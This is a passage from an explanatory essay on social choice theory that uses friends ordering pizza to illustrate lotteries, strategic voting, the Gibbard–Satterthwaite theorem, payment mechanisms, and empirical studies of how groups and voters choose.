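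The friends could also let a different person choose each time. Nobody would then wait more than nine dinners for a pizza they like, but Lackner and Maly consider this rule unacceptable because each evening it ignores what the other eight people want. People can also take turns within a single decision. Marginal Revolution's *How to choose a restaurant* (2004) describes a method in which each person shortens the list and the last one picks from what remains. With eight pizzas, Alice could keep four, Bob could keep two of those and Charlie could choose one. If their tastes are unrelated, each has a one-in-four chance of getting their favourite.

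One person can lose every vote even when tastes change from week to week. Imagine 21 friends who vote between pizza and curry at ten dinners, where each friend can approve one or both. Alice always insists on curry. At each dinner, two different friends insist on pizza and the other 18 accept either. Pizza wins all ten votes by 20 approvals to 19, although Alice disagrees with each of the others only once. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that when disagreements are this rare, a rule can keep everyone's losses to a small share of the dinners over a long enough period. The rule raises a person's weight by a fixed percentage after each loss and picks the option that adds the least weight overall. If the group instead always sides with whoever has lost most, somebody can still lose about half the time.

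### Drawing one ballot from a hat

In another post, *Democracy for lunch* (2016), MacIver recommends approval voting for a big annual dinner but a random ballot for a weekly lunch. Everyone writes down their favourite place, and the group draws one slip from a hat. If four people in nine are vegetarian, the group will choose vegetarian-friendly places about four times in nine. MacIver prefers this to drawing a person's name and asking them to choose, because people choosing in front of the others tend to go along with the majority.

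Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of first choices. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) explores the same idea for electing legislators. For a group of friends, the rule's main advantage over Perpetual Consensus is that nobody has to keep records, but its results are less even. Over nine dinners, the four barbecue lovers have only a 26 percent chance of getting their pizza exactly four times, and a 16 percent chance of getting it twice or less.

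A theoretical argument also supports the rule. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a consequence of a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard. Random dictatorships are the only rules using chance under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences and the group never picks something that everyone likes less than another option.

The drawback is that the draw uses only each person's first choice. On the Math Club's 55 ballots, cheese has the best chance of winning, 33 percent, even though 37 people rank it last. Ham, which beats every other topping in a two-way vote, has only an 11 percent chance.

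### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a random choice among alternatives, with the probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. To find one for Tuesday's majority cycle, let *a*, *m* and *p* be the probabilities of anchovies, mushrooms and pepperoni. Each pizza beats one of the others by one vote and loses to the other by one vote.

- Against anchovies, the lottery wins by one vote if it draws pepperoni and loses by one if it draws mushrooms. To avoid losing on average, it needs *p* ≥ *m*.
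- Against mushrooms, it wins with anchovies and loses with pepperoni, so it needs *a* ≥ *p*.
- Against pepperoni, it wins with mushrooms and loses with anchovies, so it needs *m* ≥ *a*.

Together these give *p* ≥ *m* ≥ *a* ≥ *p*, so all three probabilities are equal and each pizza has a one-in-three chance. By the same reasoning, people should play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

The probabilities are unequal if the majorities have different sizes. In the earlier example with 39 ballots, A beats B by 11 votes, B beats C by 15, and C beats A by 13. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 15/39, B gets 13/39 and C gets 11/39.

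Random dictatorship also gives each pizza a one-in-three chance on Tuesday, but the two rules often give different results. If one alternative beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the Math Club would get ham. But MacIver's nine friends would get pizza every time, so a maximal lottery doesn't help a permanent minority.

The case for maximal lotteries is that they behave consistently when the group or the menu changes. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, given some basic requirements, only maximal lotteries meet two conditions. First, if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they should be able to choose it when they merge. Second, adding variants of a pizza shouldn't change the chances of the other pizzas, and the variants should divide their combined chance as they would if they were the only pizzas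 on the menu. When the friends' menu included tinned mushrooms as well as fresh, a series of majority votes left them with tinned, though everyone preferred fresh. A maximal lottery gives tinned mushrooms no chance and leaves the other three pizzas at one-third each.

### Fair chances and disappointing results

Before Tuesday's draw, each friend has an equal chance of getting their best, middle or worst pizza, but whatever the result, one friend gets their worst. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes between judging a lottery by the worst-off person's prospects before the draw and judging it by the worst-off person's result afterwards. If we score disappointment as 0 for a person's best pizza, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the worst, each friend's expected disappointment before the draw is 1, but the most disappointed friend always ends up with 2.

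A fair draw gives that person a reason to accept the result, because nobody favoured the others, but it doesn't make the pizza any better. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are more acceptable when a group decides often, since good and bad luck can even out, and they suggest maximal lotteries for coworkers choosing where to have lunch. Saunders also thinks lotteries suit friends choosing a restaurant, who trust each other and have little at stake. But he thinks majority rule may be better if the majority changes from one decision to the next, because a lottery would often satisfy fewer people.

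Drawing lots can also miss a good compromise. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each give their own favourite pizza 10 points, the other two favourites 0 and four-cheese 9. A random ballot gives each person an average of 3.3 points, while four-cheese would give everyone 9. But nobody has a reason to write four-cheese on their slip, because if that slip is drawn, writing their favourite would have given them 10.

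In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons propose two methods to fix this. One picks the lottery with the highest Nash product of people's expected scores. Here it chooses four-cheese for certain, but if four-cheese weren't on the menu, it would give each favourite a one-in-three chance.

Their other method, MaxParC, lets people make their approval depend on what others do. Each friend could approve four-cheese on condition that fewer than 30 percent of the group refuse it, which for three people means nobody. The group then draws one ballot at random and, of the pizzas approved on that ballot, orders the one with the most approvals overall. If all three friends approve four-cheese on this condition, they get it. If Charlie refuses, the other two approvals no longer count, and he is back to an average of 3.3 points. The condition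 has to be strict, or Charlie would gain by refusing. If the others still approved four-cheese after one refusal, he would have a one-in-three chance of pineapple and a two-in-three chance of four-cheese, for an average of 9.3 points.

Heitzig and Simmons tested their methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They concluded that the loss of total welfare from fairness and consensus is small compared with the inequality that majority rule causes. The simulations don't show whether real friends would put up with the extra complexity.

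### Half-and-half pizzas and side payments

Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a lottery can also represent shares of something divisible. Instead of drawing lots on Tuesday, the friends could order one pizza with each topping on a third of it, and each of them would be certain to get their favourite. This is the best solution if the pizzeria offers it and the toppings don't spread. It doesn't help someone with a serious shellfish allergy if another third has prawns on it.

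Friends who can't divide the pizza may still be able to share the benefits. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* recommends choosing the option with the largest total gain, measured in money, and then sharing that gain. When Alice and Bob paid Charlie to accept pepperoni, the group gained three dollars, because pepperoni was worth eight dollars to them together and cost him five. But any payment between $2.50 and $4 each would have left nobody worse off, so they still have to agree on a fair price.

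The article's example shows how hard that can be. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob for ten million dollars. They get the most money if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice, but how much should he pay her? The article favours half of the billion dollars, because Bob can't get the money without Alice's agreement. One commenter objects that this ignores how much more the tokens are worth to Bob.

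Money puts everyone's preferences on a common scale, which the friends' scores didn't do. But people's offers also depend on how much money they have. If Charlie is broke, he may offer only a dollar to avoid a pizza he hates.

MacIver suggests an informal version in which people buy slips for the hat. One slip costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9, and the money goes towards the bill. If Alice buys three slips while Bob and Charlie buy one each, she has a three-in-five chance of getting her choice and pays £9 of the £11 raised.

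Sometimes a group can't divide its choice, take turns or compensate the people who lose out. Three friends choosing a flat to share can't rent a third of each one or move every week, and they may have no money left for compensation. A country either goes to war or doesn't. An AI model can give different people different answers, but a law on what all such models may do has to be the same for everyone it covers. These groups could still draw lots, but Brandl and colleagues expect a lottery to be highly controversial for something like a presidential election, where the losers would have to live with one unlucky draw for years.

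## When misreporting your taste pays

Pineapple beat ham by only two points in the Math Club's Borda count. Twelve people rank mushroom first, ham second, pineapple third, pepperoni fourth and cheese last. Mushroom is 35 points behind and can't win, but any one of these voters can make ham win instead of pineapple by falsely ranking ham first, mushroom second, pepperoni third, cheese fourth and pineapple last.

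| | Ham | Pineapple | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the honest ballot | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Points from the false ballot | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Club total with the honest ballot | 134 | 136 | 107 | 101 | 72 |
| Club total with the false ballot | 135 | 134 | 108 | 100 | 73 |

If the voter moves pineapple to the bottom, it loses two points, which alone would only tie it with ham. Moving ham to the top gives it one more point, so ham wins 135 to 134 and the voter gets their second choice instead of their third.

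This is called strategic voting, or manipulation. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever ballots the others cast. None of the club's other rules is strategy-proof either, and the same 55 ballots are enough to show it, though here the liars have to act as a group:

| Rule | Honest winner | False ballots | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | cheese | all 9 pineapple fans put pepperoni first | pepperoni, 19 to 18 |
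| Top-two runoff | mushroom | 4 cheese fans put pineapple first | pineapple |
| Sequential runoff | pepperoni | 4 cheese fans put pineapple first | pineapple |
| Black's rule | ham | 6 cheese fans put ham last | pineapple |

In every row, the people who lie get a pizza they actually prefer to the original winner. Under Black's rule, for example, the six false ballots make ham lose to mushroom by 28 to 27. No topping then beats all the others, so the winner is the topping with the highest Borda count, which is pineapple.

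### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that a better counting rule can't solve this problem. Their theorem is about rules that take a ranking from each person in a finite group, accept every possible ranking and always name a single winner without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win under such a rule, then one of these is true:

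- The rule has a dictator, a person who always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win.
- In some profile, somebody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Political scientist Mahendra Prasad called this "probably the most important theorem in all of social science" in a 2019 talk. Moulin describes it as technically equivalent to Arrow's theorem. We can prove it by turning a strategy-proof rule into a group ranking of the kind Arrow studied.

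Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and every pizza on the menu can win. Then a winning pizza must keep winning if people change their ballots without moving any other pizza from below it to above it. Suppose instead that mushroom wins, Alice changes her ballot in this way, and pepperoni then wins. If her old ballot ranks pepperoni above mushroom, someone whose true tastes match the old ballot gains by casting the new one. If her old ballot ranks mushroom above pepperoni, so does her new one, and someone whose true tastes match the new ballot gains by casting the old one.

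The Borda count fails this test. When all 55 people moved pepperoni to the bottom of their ballots, nothing rose above pineapple, yet ham replaced pineapple as the winner. So if they change their ballots one at a time, at least one of them has a reason to lie.

Next, if everyone puts the same pizza first, it must win. It wins with some set of ballots, and it still wins if we move it to the top of every ballot. So if everyone puts mushroom and pepperoni in the top two places, one of them must win. If ham won instead, we could move mushroom to first place on every ballot without moving anything above ham, so ham would still win. But this contradicts the first result, because everyone now puts mushroom first.

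This lets us rank any two pizzas for the group. We move both to the top of every ballot, keep each person's order of the two, and see which wins. The order of the other pizzas can't affect the result, so the ranking satisfies independence. It satisfies unanimity because a pizza that everyone puts first wins. It has no cycles because, if we move three pizzas to the top, the winner still wins when either of the others drops back down. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator. The rule's actual winner is always at the top of this ranking, so the dictator always gets their favourite pizza.

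The economist William Vickrey had already conjectured a connection between strategy-proofness and independence, according to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011). The false Borda ballot illustrates the connection. The voter who wanted ham instead of pineapple hurt pineapple by moving pepperoni and cheese above it. Under a rule that satisfied independence, moving those two could not have changed how ham ranked against pineapple.

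Gibbard's original result also covers score and approval ballots, in the sense that the best ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote. If Alice likes pepperoni best and four-cheese almost as much, she should approve four-cheese when its main rival is plain, but not when its main rival is pepperoni.

### How often can people gain?

The theorem guarantees only that somebody can gain in at least one profile. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), by Mossel and Rácz, gives a lower limit on how often this happens when all ballots are equally likely. The limit depends on how different the rule is from those that nobody can manipulate. It shrinks only polynomially as the group and the menu grow, but for 55 people and five pizzas it is already less than one in 10²⁷¹. The result rules out almost perfect safety from manipulation in a certain mathematical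 sense, but it gives no useful estimate for a pizza order.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) tested more than 11,000 preference profiles based on Netflix ratings, with three to eleven options each. A profile counted as vulnerable if some group of voters could all gain by misreporting together. Under the sequential runoff, fewer than 12 percent of profiles were vulnerable, regardless of the number of options. Under the Borda count, far more were vulnerable, and the share rose with the number of options. The rules ranked similarly in data from political elections, although the rates were lower. Durand's explanation is that one option is usually stronger than the rest, and the rules differ in how large its lead must be before misreporting becomes useless.

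Changing the result of a large election usually takes many people. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes a threshold for the size of the group needed. For many voting rules, and under some assumptions about how people vote, this threshold is near the square root of the number of voters. As the electorate grows, a group well below that size almost never has enough votes to change the result, while a group well above it almost always does. For 10,000 voters, the threshold is around 100 people.

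### How much is a lie worth?

To get the same result without lying, the mushroom fan would have needed to bring three friends with the same tastes. Each extra honest ballot adds three points to ham and two to pineapple, so two ballots produce a tie at 140, and a third makes ham win 143 to 142.

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to measure voting rules in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* They prove that under the Borda count a lie is never worth more than *m* − 2 extra honest ballots, where *m* is the number of alternatives. With five pizzas the limit is three, so no lie under Borda could have been worth more than the mushroom fan's. Under plurality, the limit is about half the number of voters, or 27 for the Math Club. Under the sequential runoff, it can reach one less than the number of voters, or 54. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters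 alike and lets every alternative win can guarantee a limit below *m* − 2 for groups of all sizes.

The Borda count does best on this measure (how much a lie can achieve) and badly on Durand's (how often lying works). Opportunities to lie are common under Borda and rarer under the sequential runoff. But each lie has limited power under Borda, while a single lie under the runoff can occasionally do more than a large number of extra honest votes. For friends choosing dinner, how often lying works probably matters more, since they can't add 54 voters.

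### What the liar has to know

The mushroom fan needed to know that pineapple and ham were leading, no more than two points apart. If pineapple had been five points ahead, the lie would not have changed the result. If mushroom had been close to winning, ranking it second could have made it lose.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically, to study how much a voter needs to know to do so. Each network cast one ballot in a group of 5 to 21 voters choosing among three to six options. It received its voter's utilities and partial information about the other voters, such as which option would win each two-way vote. Under the Borda count, the networks could gain a lot from this information alone. The paper quotes Borda as saying that his method was "intended for only honest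 men". Under the sequential runoff, the networks gained much less, although a voter who knew every ballot could have gained a good deal. Averaged over the kinds of preferences the study simulated, Minimax and Split Cycle, which always elect the Condorcet winner, were the most resistant to manipulation of the eight rules tested.

Some researchers hoped that working out a successful lie would be too hard even for people who know all the ballots. For some rules, including the sequential runoff, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the menu grows. This offers little protection when the menu is small, because a voter with a computer can try all 120 ways to rank five pizzas. Conitzer and Walsh report that even with hundreds of alternatives, a program could often find a successful lie quickly under the sequential runoff.

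Voters can also misreport their preferences by leaving candidates off their ballots. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) applied several versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections in which many voters hadn't ranked every candidate. One version gave voters an obvious reason to list only their first choice.

### Does it hurt the group?

The mushroom fan's lie arguably did the club no harm, since it replaced pineapple with ham, the Condorcet winner. If the nine pineapple fans lied to defeat cheese under plurality, they would help the group even more, because most of the club ranks cheese last.

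The trouble starts when more people join in. Suppose all 12 mushroom fans cast the false ballot. The 18 cheese fans, who prefer pineapple to ham, respond by putting pineapple first and ham last, with cheese, pepperoni and mushroom in between. The totals are now:

| Pepperoni | Pineapple | Ham | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 130 | 110 | 107 | 66 |

Pepperoni wins, although all 30 people who lied actually rank it fourth, below both ham and pineapple. Neither side wanted pepperoni, but both gave it their extra points because that seemed harmless.

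Conitzer and Walsh list other problems with strategic voting. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose and votes for something else, and afterwards nobody can tell from the ballots how popular it was. People who know more about the others' votes gain influence over people who know less. Everyone also wastes time planning their ballots. Unequal knowledge may be less of a problem in small groups, since friends usually know what the others like, but that knowledge also makes it easier for them to lie successfully. Stanford's chapter notes that people whose judgments are used to train AI systems may answer strategically too.

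### Where honesty is the best policy

The theorem assumes that at least three alternatives can win, that people may have any preferences, and that chance plays no part. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes a strategy-proof rule without a dictator possible.

Majority voting between two pizzas is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can get a pizza they like better by lying about their taste. If Alice prefers mushroom to pepperoni, her only possible lie is to vote for pepperoni, which can never make mushroom win. With a longer menu, the friends can still prevent lying from helping anyone by agreeing to vote only on mushroom and pepperoni, but then they can't have pineapple, even if all three prefer it.

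When preferences are single-peaked, the friends can each name their favourite level of heat and order the median. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 Alice wants 1, Bob wants 4 and Charlie wants 7. The median is 4. If Charlie says 10, the median is still 4. He can move it only by naming a number below 4, which gives him an even milder pizza. The average is also 4, but Charlie can raise it to 5 by saying 10, so averaging rewards people for exaggerating.

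Moulin proves that when the median is chosen, even a group can't gain by lying about their favourites. Suppose some people lie and the pizza gets spicier. Everyone whose favourite was at or below the old median is now worse off, so none of them would have joined in. They are a majority, so if they all report honestly, the median can't go up. The same argument in reverse covers a milder pizza.

Protection against misreporting depends on both the median rule and single-peaked preferences. In Moulin's example, adapted here to pizzas, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, but the group uses the Borda count. Five people rank mild, medium, hot, and four rank medium, mild, hot. Mild wins 14 to 13. If the four who prefer medium falsely rank mild last, medium wins 13 to 10.

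The median rule also fails if somebody's tastes don't fit the line. Suppose Charlie likes hot best, mild second and medium least, while Alice wants mild and Bob wants medium. If everyone votes honestly, the group gets medium, Charlie's least favorite, but if he says he wants mild, mild becomes the median. Conitzer and Walsh point out that refusing to accept rankings like his would just force him to misreport.

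Random dictatorship, the ballot drawn from a hat, is strategy-proof for a simpler reason. Charlie's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case he wants it to name his favourite. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) also describes a rule that draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. Once the group has drawn the pair, this works like an ordinary vote on two pizzas. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule using chance is a mixture of rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or allows only two alternatives to win.

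Drawing two pizzas at random and voting between them can select a pizza that everyone likes less than another on the menu. On the evening when the menu had fresh and tinned mushrooms, the friends might have drawn tinned mushrooms and pepperoni. Alice and Bob would then have voted for tinned, though all three friends preferred fresh. Random dictatorship never does this, but Gibbard showed that if the friends also insist that no other lottery could give all of them a higher expected utility, the only strategy-proof rules left are ordinary dictatorships. Random dictatorship fails this stricter test whenever everyone would rather have a compromise such as four-cheese than the favourite of a randomly chosen friend.

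### Paying for a decisive vote

The friends can also use money to encourage honest reports. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke described a method now called the pivotal mechanism. Each person reports how much more their preferred pizza is worth to them than the other, and the group orders the pizza with the larger total. A person pays only if their report changes the result, and the payment equals the net loss that change causes everyone else.

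Suppose pepperoni is worth $4 more than mushroom to Alice and $3 more to Bob, while mushroom is worth $9 more than pepperoni to Charlie. The totals are $9 for mushroom and $7 for pepperoni, so they order mushroom. Without Charlie they would have ordered pepperoni, so he pays the $7 that Alice and Bob lose. Mushroom would still have won without Alice ($9 to $3) or without Bob ($9 to $4), so neither pays anything.

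Charlie can't lower the $7 he pays for mushroom by lying, because that amount depends only on what Alice and Bob report. Any report above $7 has the same result as the truth, and any report below it gets him pepperoni and loses him his $2 net gain. If mushroom were worth only $5 more to him than pepperoni, an honest report would get him pepperoni at no charge, while claiming $9 would make him pay $7 for a $5 benefit.

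Alice and Bob wouldn't gain by exaggerating either. Alice could get pepperoni by claiming more than $6, but she would then pay $6 for something worth $4 to her. Bob would have to claim more than $5 and would pay $5 for something worth $3 to him. Charlie had a reason to exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni when Alice and Bob were paying him to accept it, but under this method exaggerating can only cost him money. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out this method because the outcomes now include payments, and the method assumes that everyone would rather pay less.

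One drawback is that the friends have to give the $7 to somebody outside the group, perhaps as a tip. If Alice and Bob shared it, Alice could gain by claiming $5.90 instead of $4. Charlie would still get mushroom but would pay $8.90, and Alice's half would rise from $3.50 to $4.45. Ordering mushroom instead of pepperoni makes the friends $2 better off in total before the payment, but after it they are $5 worse off than if they had ordered pepperoni without asking anyone what it was worth.

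Like side payments, the method gives more influence to people with more money. This matters less among friends with similar incomes than in a public decision, where a rich person's mild preference could outweigh a poor person's urgent need.

Finally, the protection against lying only works against people acting alone. If Alice and Bob both claim that pepperoni is worth $10 more to them, it wins by $20 to $9. It would still win by $10 to $9 with either one of them left out, so neither pays anything. But Alice has to trust Bob. If he reports his true value of $3 while she claims $10, pepperoni still wins and he still pays nothing, but she has to pay $6.

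## How real groups choose, and what people think is fair

Most of the ballots so far are theorists' inventions, designed to show how a rule can go wrong, so they can't tell us how often one does. Caulfield (2022), in *Decisions, Decisions*, reports a small vote by real people. In August 2019 Caulfield, a mathematician at Gannon University in Pennsylvania, asked 58 students to imagine being in a house with friends, ten DVDs and no internet. Each student ranked all ten films and marked any they really wouldn't want to watch. Caulfield then counted the ballots in five ways:

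| Rule | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *Infinity War* | 13 first places, ahead of *Toy Story 3* with 9 |
| Sequential runoff | *Infinity War* | beats *Toy Story 3* in the last round, 37 to 21 |
| Borda count | *The Avengers* | 420 points to 402 for *Infinity War* |
| Condorcet's method | *The Avengers* | beats every other film, *Infinity War* by only 30 to 28 |
| Approval | *The Avengers* and *Toy Story 3* | 54 approvals each, one more than *Infinity War* |

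*The Avengers* would have beaten any of the other nine films in a two-way vote, but the sequential runoff eliminated it while five films were still in the running because it had only six first-place votes. Ham had the same problem in the Math Club's vote. The approval ballots hardly separated the films, because the average student approved more than eight of the ten.

Caulfield has run the exercise several times, and the rules have usually produced different winners. Once, *The Dark Knight* won under every rule, and Caulfield now advises teachers to leave out such an obvious favourite. The exercise therefore shows that it's easy to get different winners with a well-chosen list, but it's a poor guide to how often that happens when nobody has picked the options for that purpose.

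The class as a whole had no majority cycle at the top, but Caulfield found three students whose rankings of *Toy Story 3*, *Transformers* and *Frozen* formed the same cycle as the three friends' rankings on Tuesday.

### How often majorities form cycles

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
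|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils, 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian states and cities, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 5,884 |

Fewer than 1 percent of elections in the first three collections lack a Condorcet winner, compared with 26 percent of the online polls. The online polls are closer to a group choosing dinner, since those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options.

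A group can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie as well as a cycle, and ties happen easily in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts the two cases separately, in data that include sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes. In 86 percent of its elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8 percent, some option tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to another, which can happen only if there is a cycle. Among the city rankings, that share was 35 percent.

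One of the two American cases is a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The margins were so small that details of the count decided who won. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports 9,977 first-place votes for Resnick, 8,176 for Manigo, 8,147 for Hutchinson and 269 for write-in candidates. A top-two runoff would have eliminated Hutchinson, and Resnick would have beaten Manigo. The sequential runoff eliminated the write-in candidates first, and the next choices on those ballots put Hutchinson ahead of Manigo and into the final round, which he won. Officials at first declared Resnick the winner because they ran the count incorrectly.

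Voters in national elections rarely give complete rankings, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, constructed rankings from surveys covering 253 elections in 59 countries. In these surveys, 424,413 people rated how much they liked each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. Among the 41 presidential elections they found one, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they corrected the sample for under-represented groups of voters. To see whether chance had hidden any cycles, they redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples had a cycle.

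Their explanation is that most people's preferences roughly follow political ideology. Duncan Black's condition, that everyone's preferences are single-peaked along one line, fails in any large electorate because almost every possible ranking has at least one supporter. But the condition only has to hold approximately. In the Netherlands in 2017, tiny majorities separated the three parties with the closest contests, but about 80 percent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over them, and fewer than 20 percent ranked the middle party last.

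Cycles also seem rare in smaller organisations. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* uses a statistical model to reconstruct voters' likely rankings in seven associations' elections, and finds a consistent majority ordering in six. This evidence is weaker because the voters only marked which candidates they approved of and did not rank them.

Even without cycles, different voting rules can pick different winners. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4 percent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, meaning they would have won every two-way vote. But under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner came first in only 61 percent of elections. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes although, according to the survey, he would have lost a two-way vote against each of his rivals. Disagreement between rules is therefore a much more common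 problem in elections than Condorcet's paradox. The rarity of cycles in elections is less reassuring for friends choosing toppings, because toppings have no natural order.

### Choosing television for other people

Counting ballots by different rules doesn't reveal which rule people would use if nobody gave them one. Computer scientists who build group recommenders, programs that suggest a film or a restaurant to several people at once, have studied this question directly. Judith Masthoff, in *Group modeling* (2004), gave 39 computing students at the University of Brighton the ratings of three imaginary viewers for ten video clips. The students had to say which clips the three should watch together if they had time for only one, for two, and so on up to seven. Three of the clips show what was at stake:

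| | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Clip E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 630 | 7 |
| Clip F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 648 | 8 |

John and Mary both prefer A to F, so A would beat F in a majority vote. But almost all the students picked F first.

Seventeen students followed one of three rules in all seven answers. Seven chose the clips with the highest average rating. Five used maximin, known in this literature as "least misery". The other five used a mixture called average without misery, which removes every clip that anyone rates below a threshold and then picks those with the highest average from the rest. If Alice, Bob and Charlie applied this rule to their pizza scores with a threshold of 4, they would remove pepperoni and four-cheese and choose mushroom.

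No student counted first choices, and none followed the Borda count consistently. Eight put a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 ahead of one rated 6, 9 and 7, although two of the three viewers preferred the second clip and the other rated both the same. Two of the eight said they had looked at how far apart the ratings were. They were apparently willing to make people worse off to keep them equal.

This evidence is only suggestive. The students came from one lecture room and were choosing for imaginary people. The rules also often favour the same clip. Clip F comes first or joint first by sum, product and lowest rating, so choosing it doesn't show which of these a student had in mind. Masthoff warns that a student whose answers match a rule may not have been applying it. Masthoff also told 21 of the students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather, expecting them to favour him, but this made no significant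 difference.

In a second experiment, 22 members of the university's staff imagined watching with two friends and rated how satisfied all three would be with various sequences of clips. They cared more than Masthoff expected about each person seeing their favourite clip, even if someone else hated it. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where most students avoided making anyone miserable. A bad clip is soon over and a good one may follow, but a person who hates the only pizza has nothing else to look forward to, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to choosing a pizza.

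### Predicting what a group will settle on

Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023), in *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, tried to predict a group's choice from its members' private preferences. Their data came from 282 people at several European universities, who privately ranked or rated ten travel destinations. These people then formed 79 groups of up to five, and each group talked face to face and agreed on one destination that its members would like to visit together.

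Of the simple rules, averaging the ratings best predicted which destination a group chose, and picking the destination with the single highest rating did worst. A program that learned from other groups' average ratings and choices was right almost 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random guess. The researchers also showed the ratings to ten computer science students and colleagues, who guessed right 37 percent of the time on average, with the best reaching 46 percent.

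Even the best method missed about half of the choices. This may be partly because members couldn't look at their earlier ratings while they talked, and the conversation may have changed what they wanted. Seventy-nine groups is also a small number to learn from. The evidence on how groups behave is still stronger than Masthoff's, because these people had to persuade one another. It is less useful for learning what people think is fair. A group may settle on the destination with the highest average because its members think that is right, or because more people argue for it than for any other.

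To get more data, the researchers added invented groups in which everyone favours the same destination and the group chooses it. They call this a fundamental axiom of social choice, but the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family that broke it. In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), Harvey recalls a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, when his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. All four family members agreed. After a miserable trip, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

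Harvey's story is an anecdote, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. The family hid their preferences out of politeness and gained nothing by it, unlike the strategic voters in the Math Club example. A better counting rule would not have helped, but a written ballot before anyone spoke might have.

### Which compromise looks fair?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge between adding up utilities and multiplying them. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of 33 people. In one version the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

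| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding favours the second proposal and multiplying favours the third. Other versions replaced dollars with shorter waits, shorter journeys or extra years of life. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

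Because the numbers are hard to compare at a glance, some participants also saw charts. One showed each proposal as a set of bars, whose total area corresponds to the sum. Another showed each proposal as a three-dimensional box, whose volume corresponds to the product. These were the choices in cases where the two rules disagreed:

| Charts shown | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
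|---|---|---|
| none | 54% | 17% |
| bars | 67% | 18% |
| boxes | 76% | 12% |
| both | 73% | 11% |

The bar charts should have favoured the sum, but people who saw them still preferred the product by almost four to one. When both rules picked the same proposal, at least 64 percent of the people with charts chose it, compared with 42 percent of those without. Guessing among three options would have given 33 percent, so many people without charts were probably struggling with the numbers.

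People in this experiment clearly preferred the product to the sum, but it is less clear why. Moore and colleagues call the product a "contractualist" rule, meaning one based on what everybody could agree to, and conclude that people have contractualist intuitions. They don't suppose that anyone multiplied the numbers in their head. In the example, people may just have disliked a proposal that gave one group almost nothing. All the amounts in the main set of cases were 1, 51 or 101, and a single 1 in place of a 51 or 101 makes the product much smaller.

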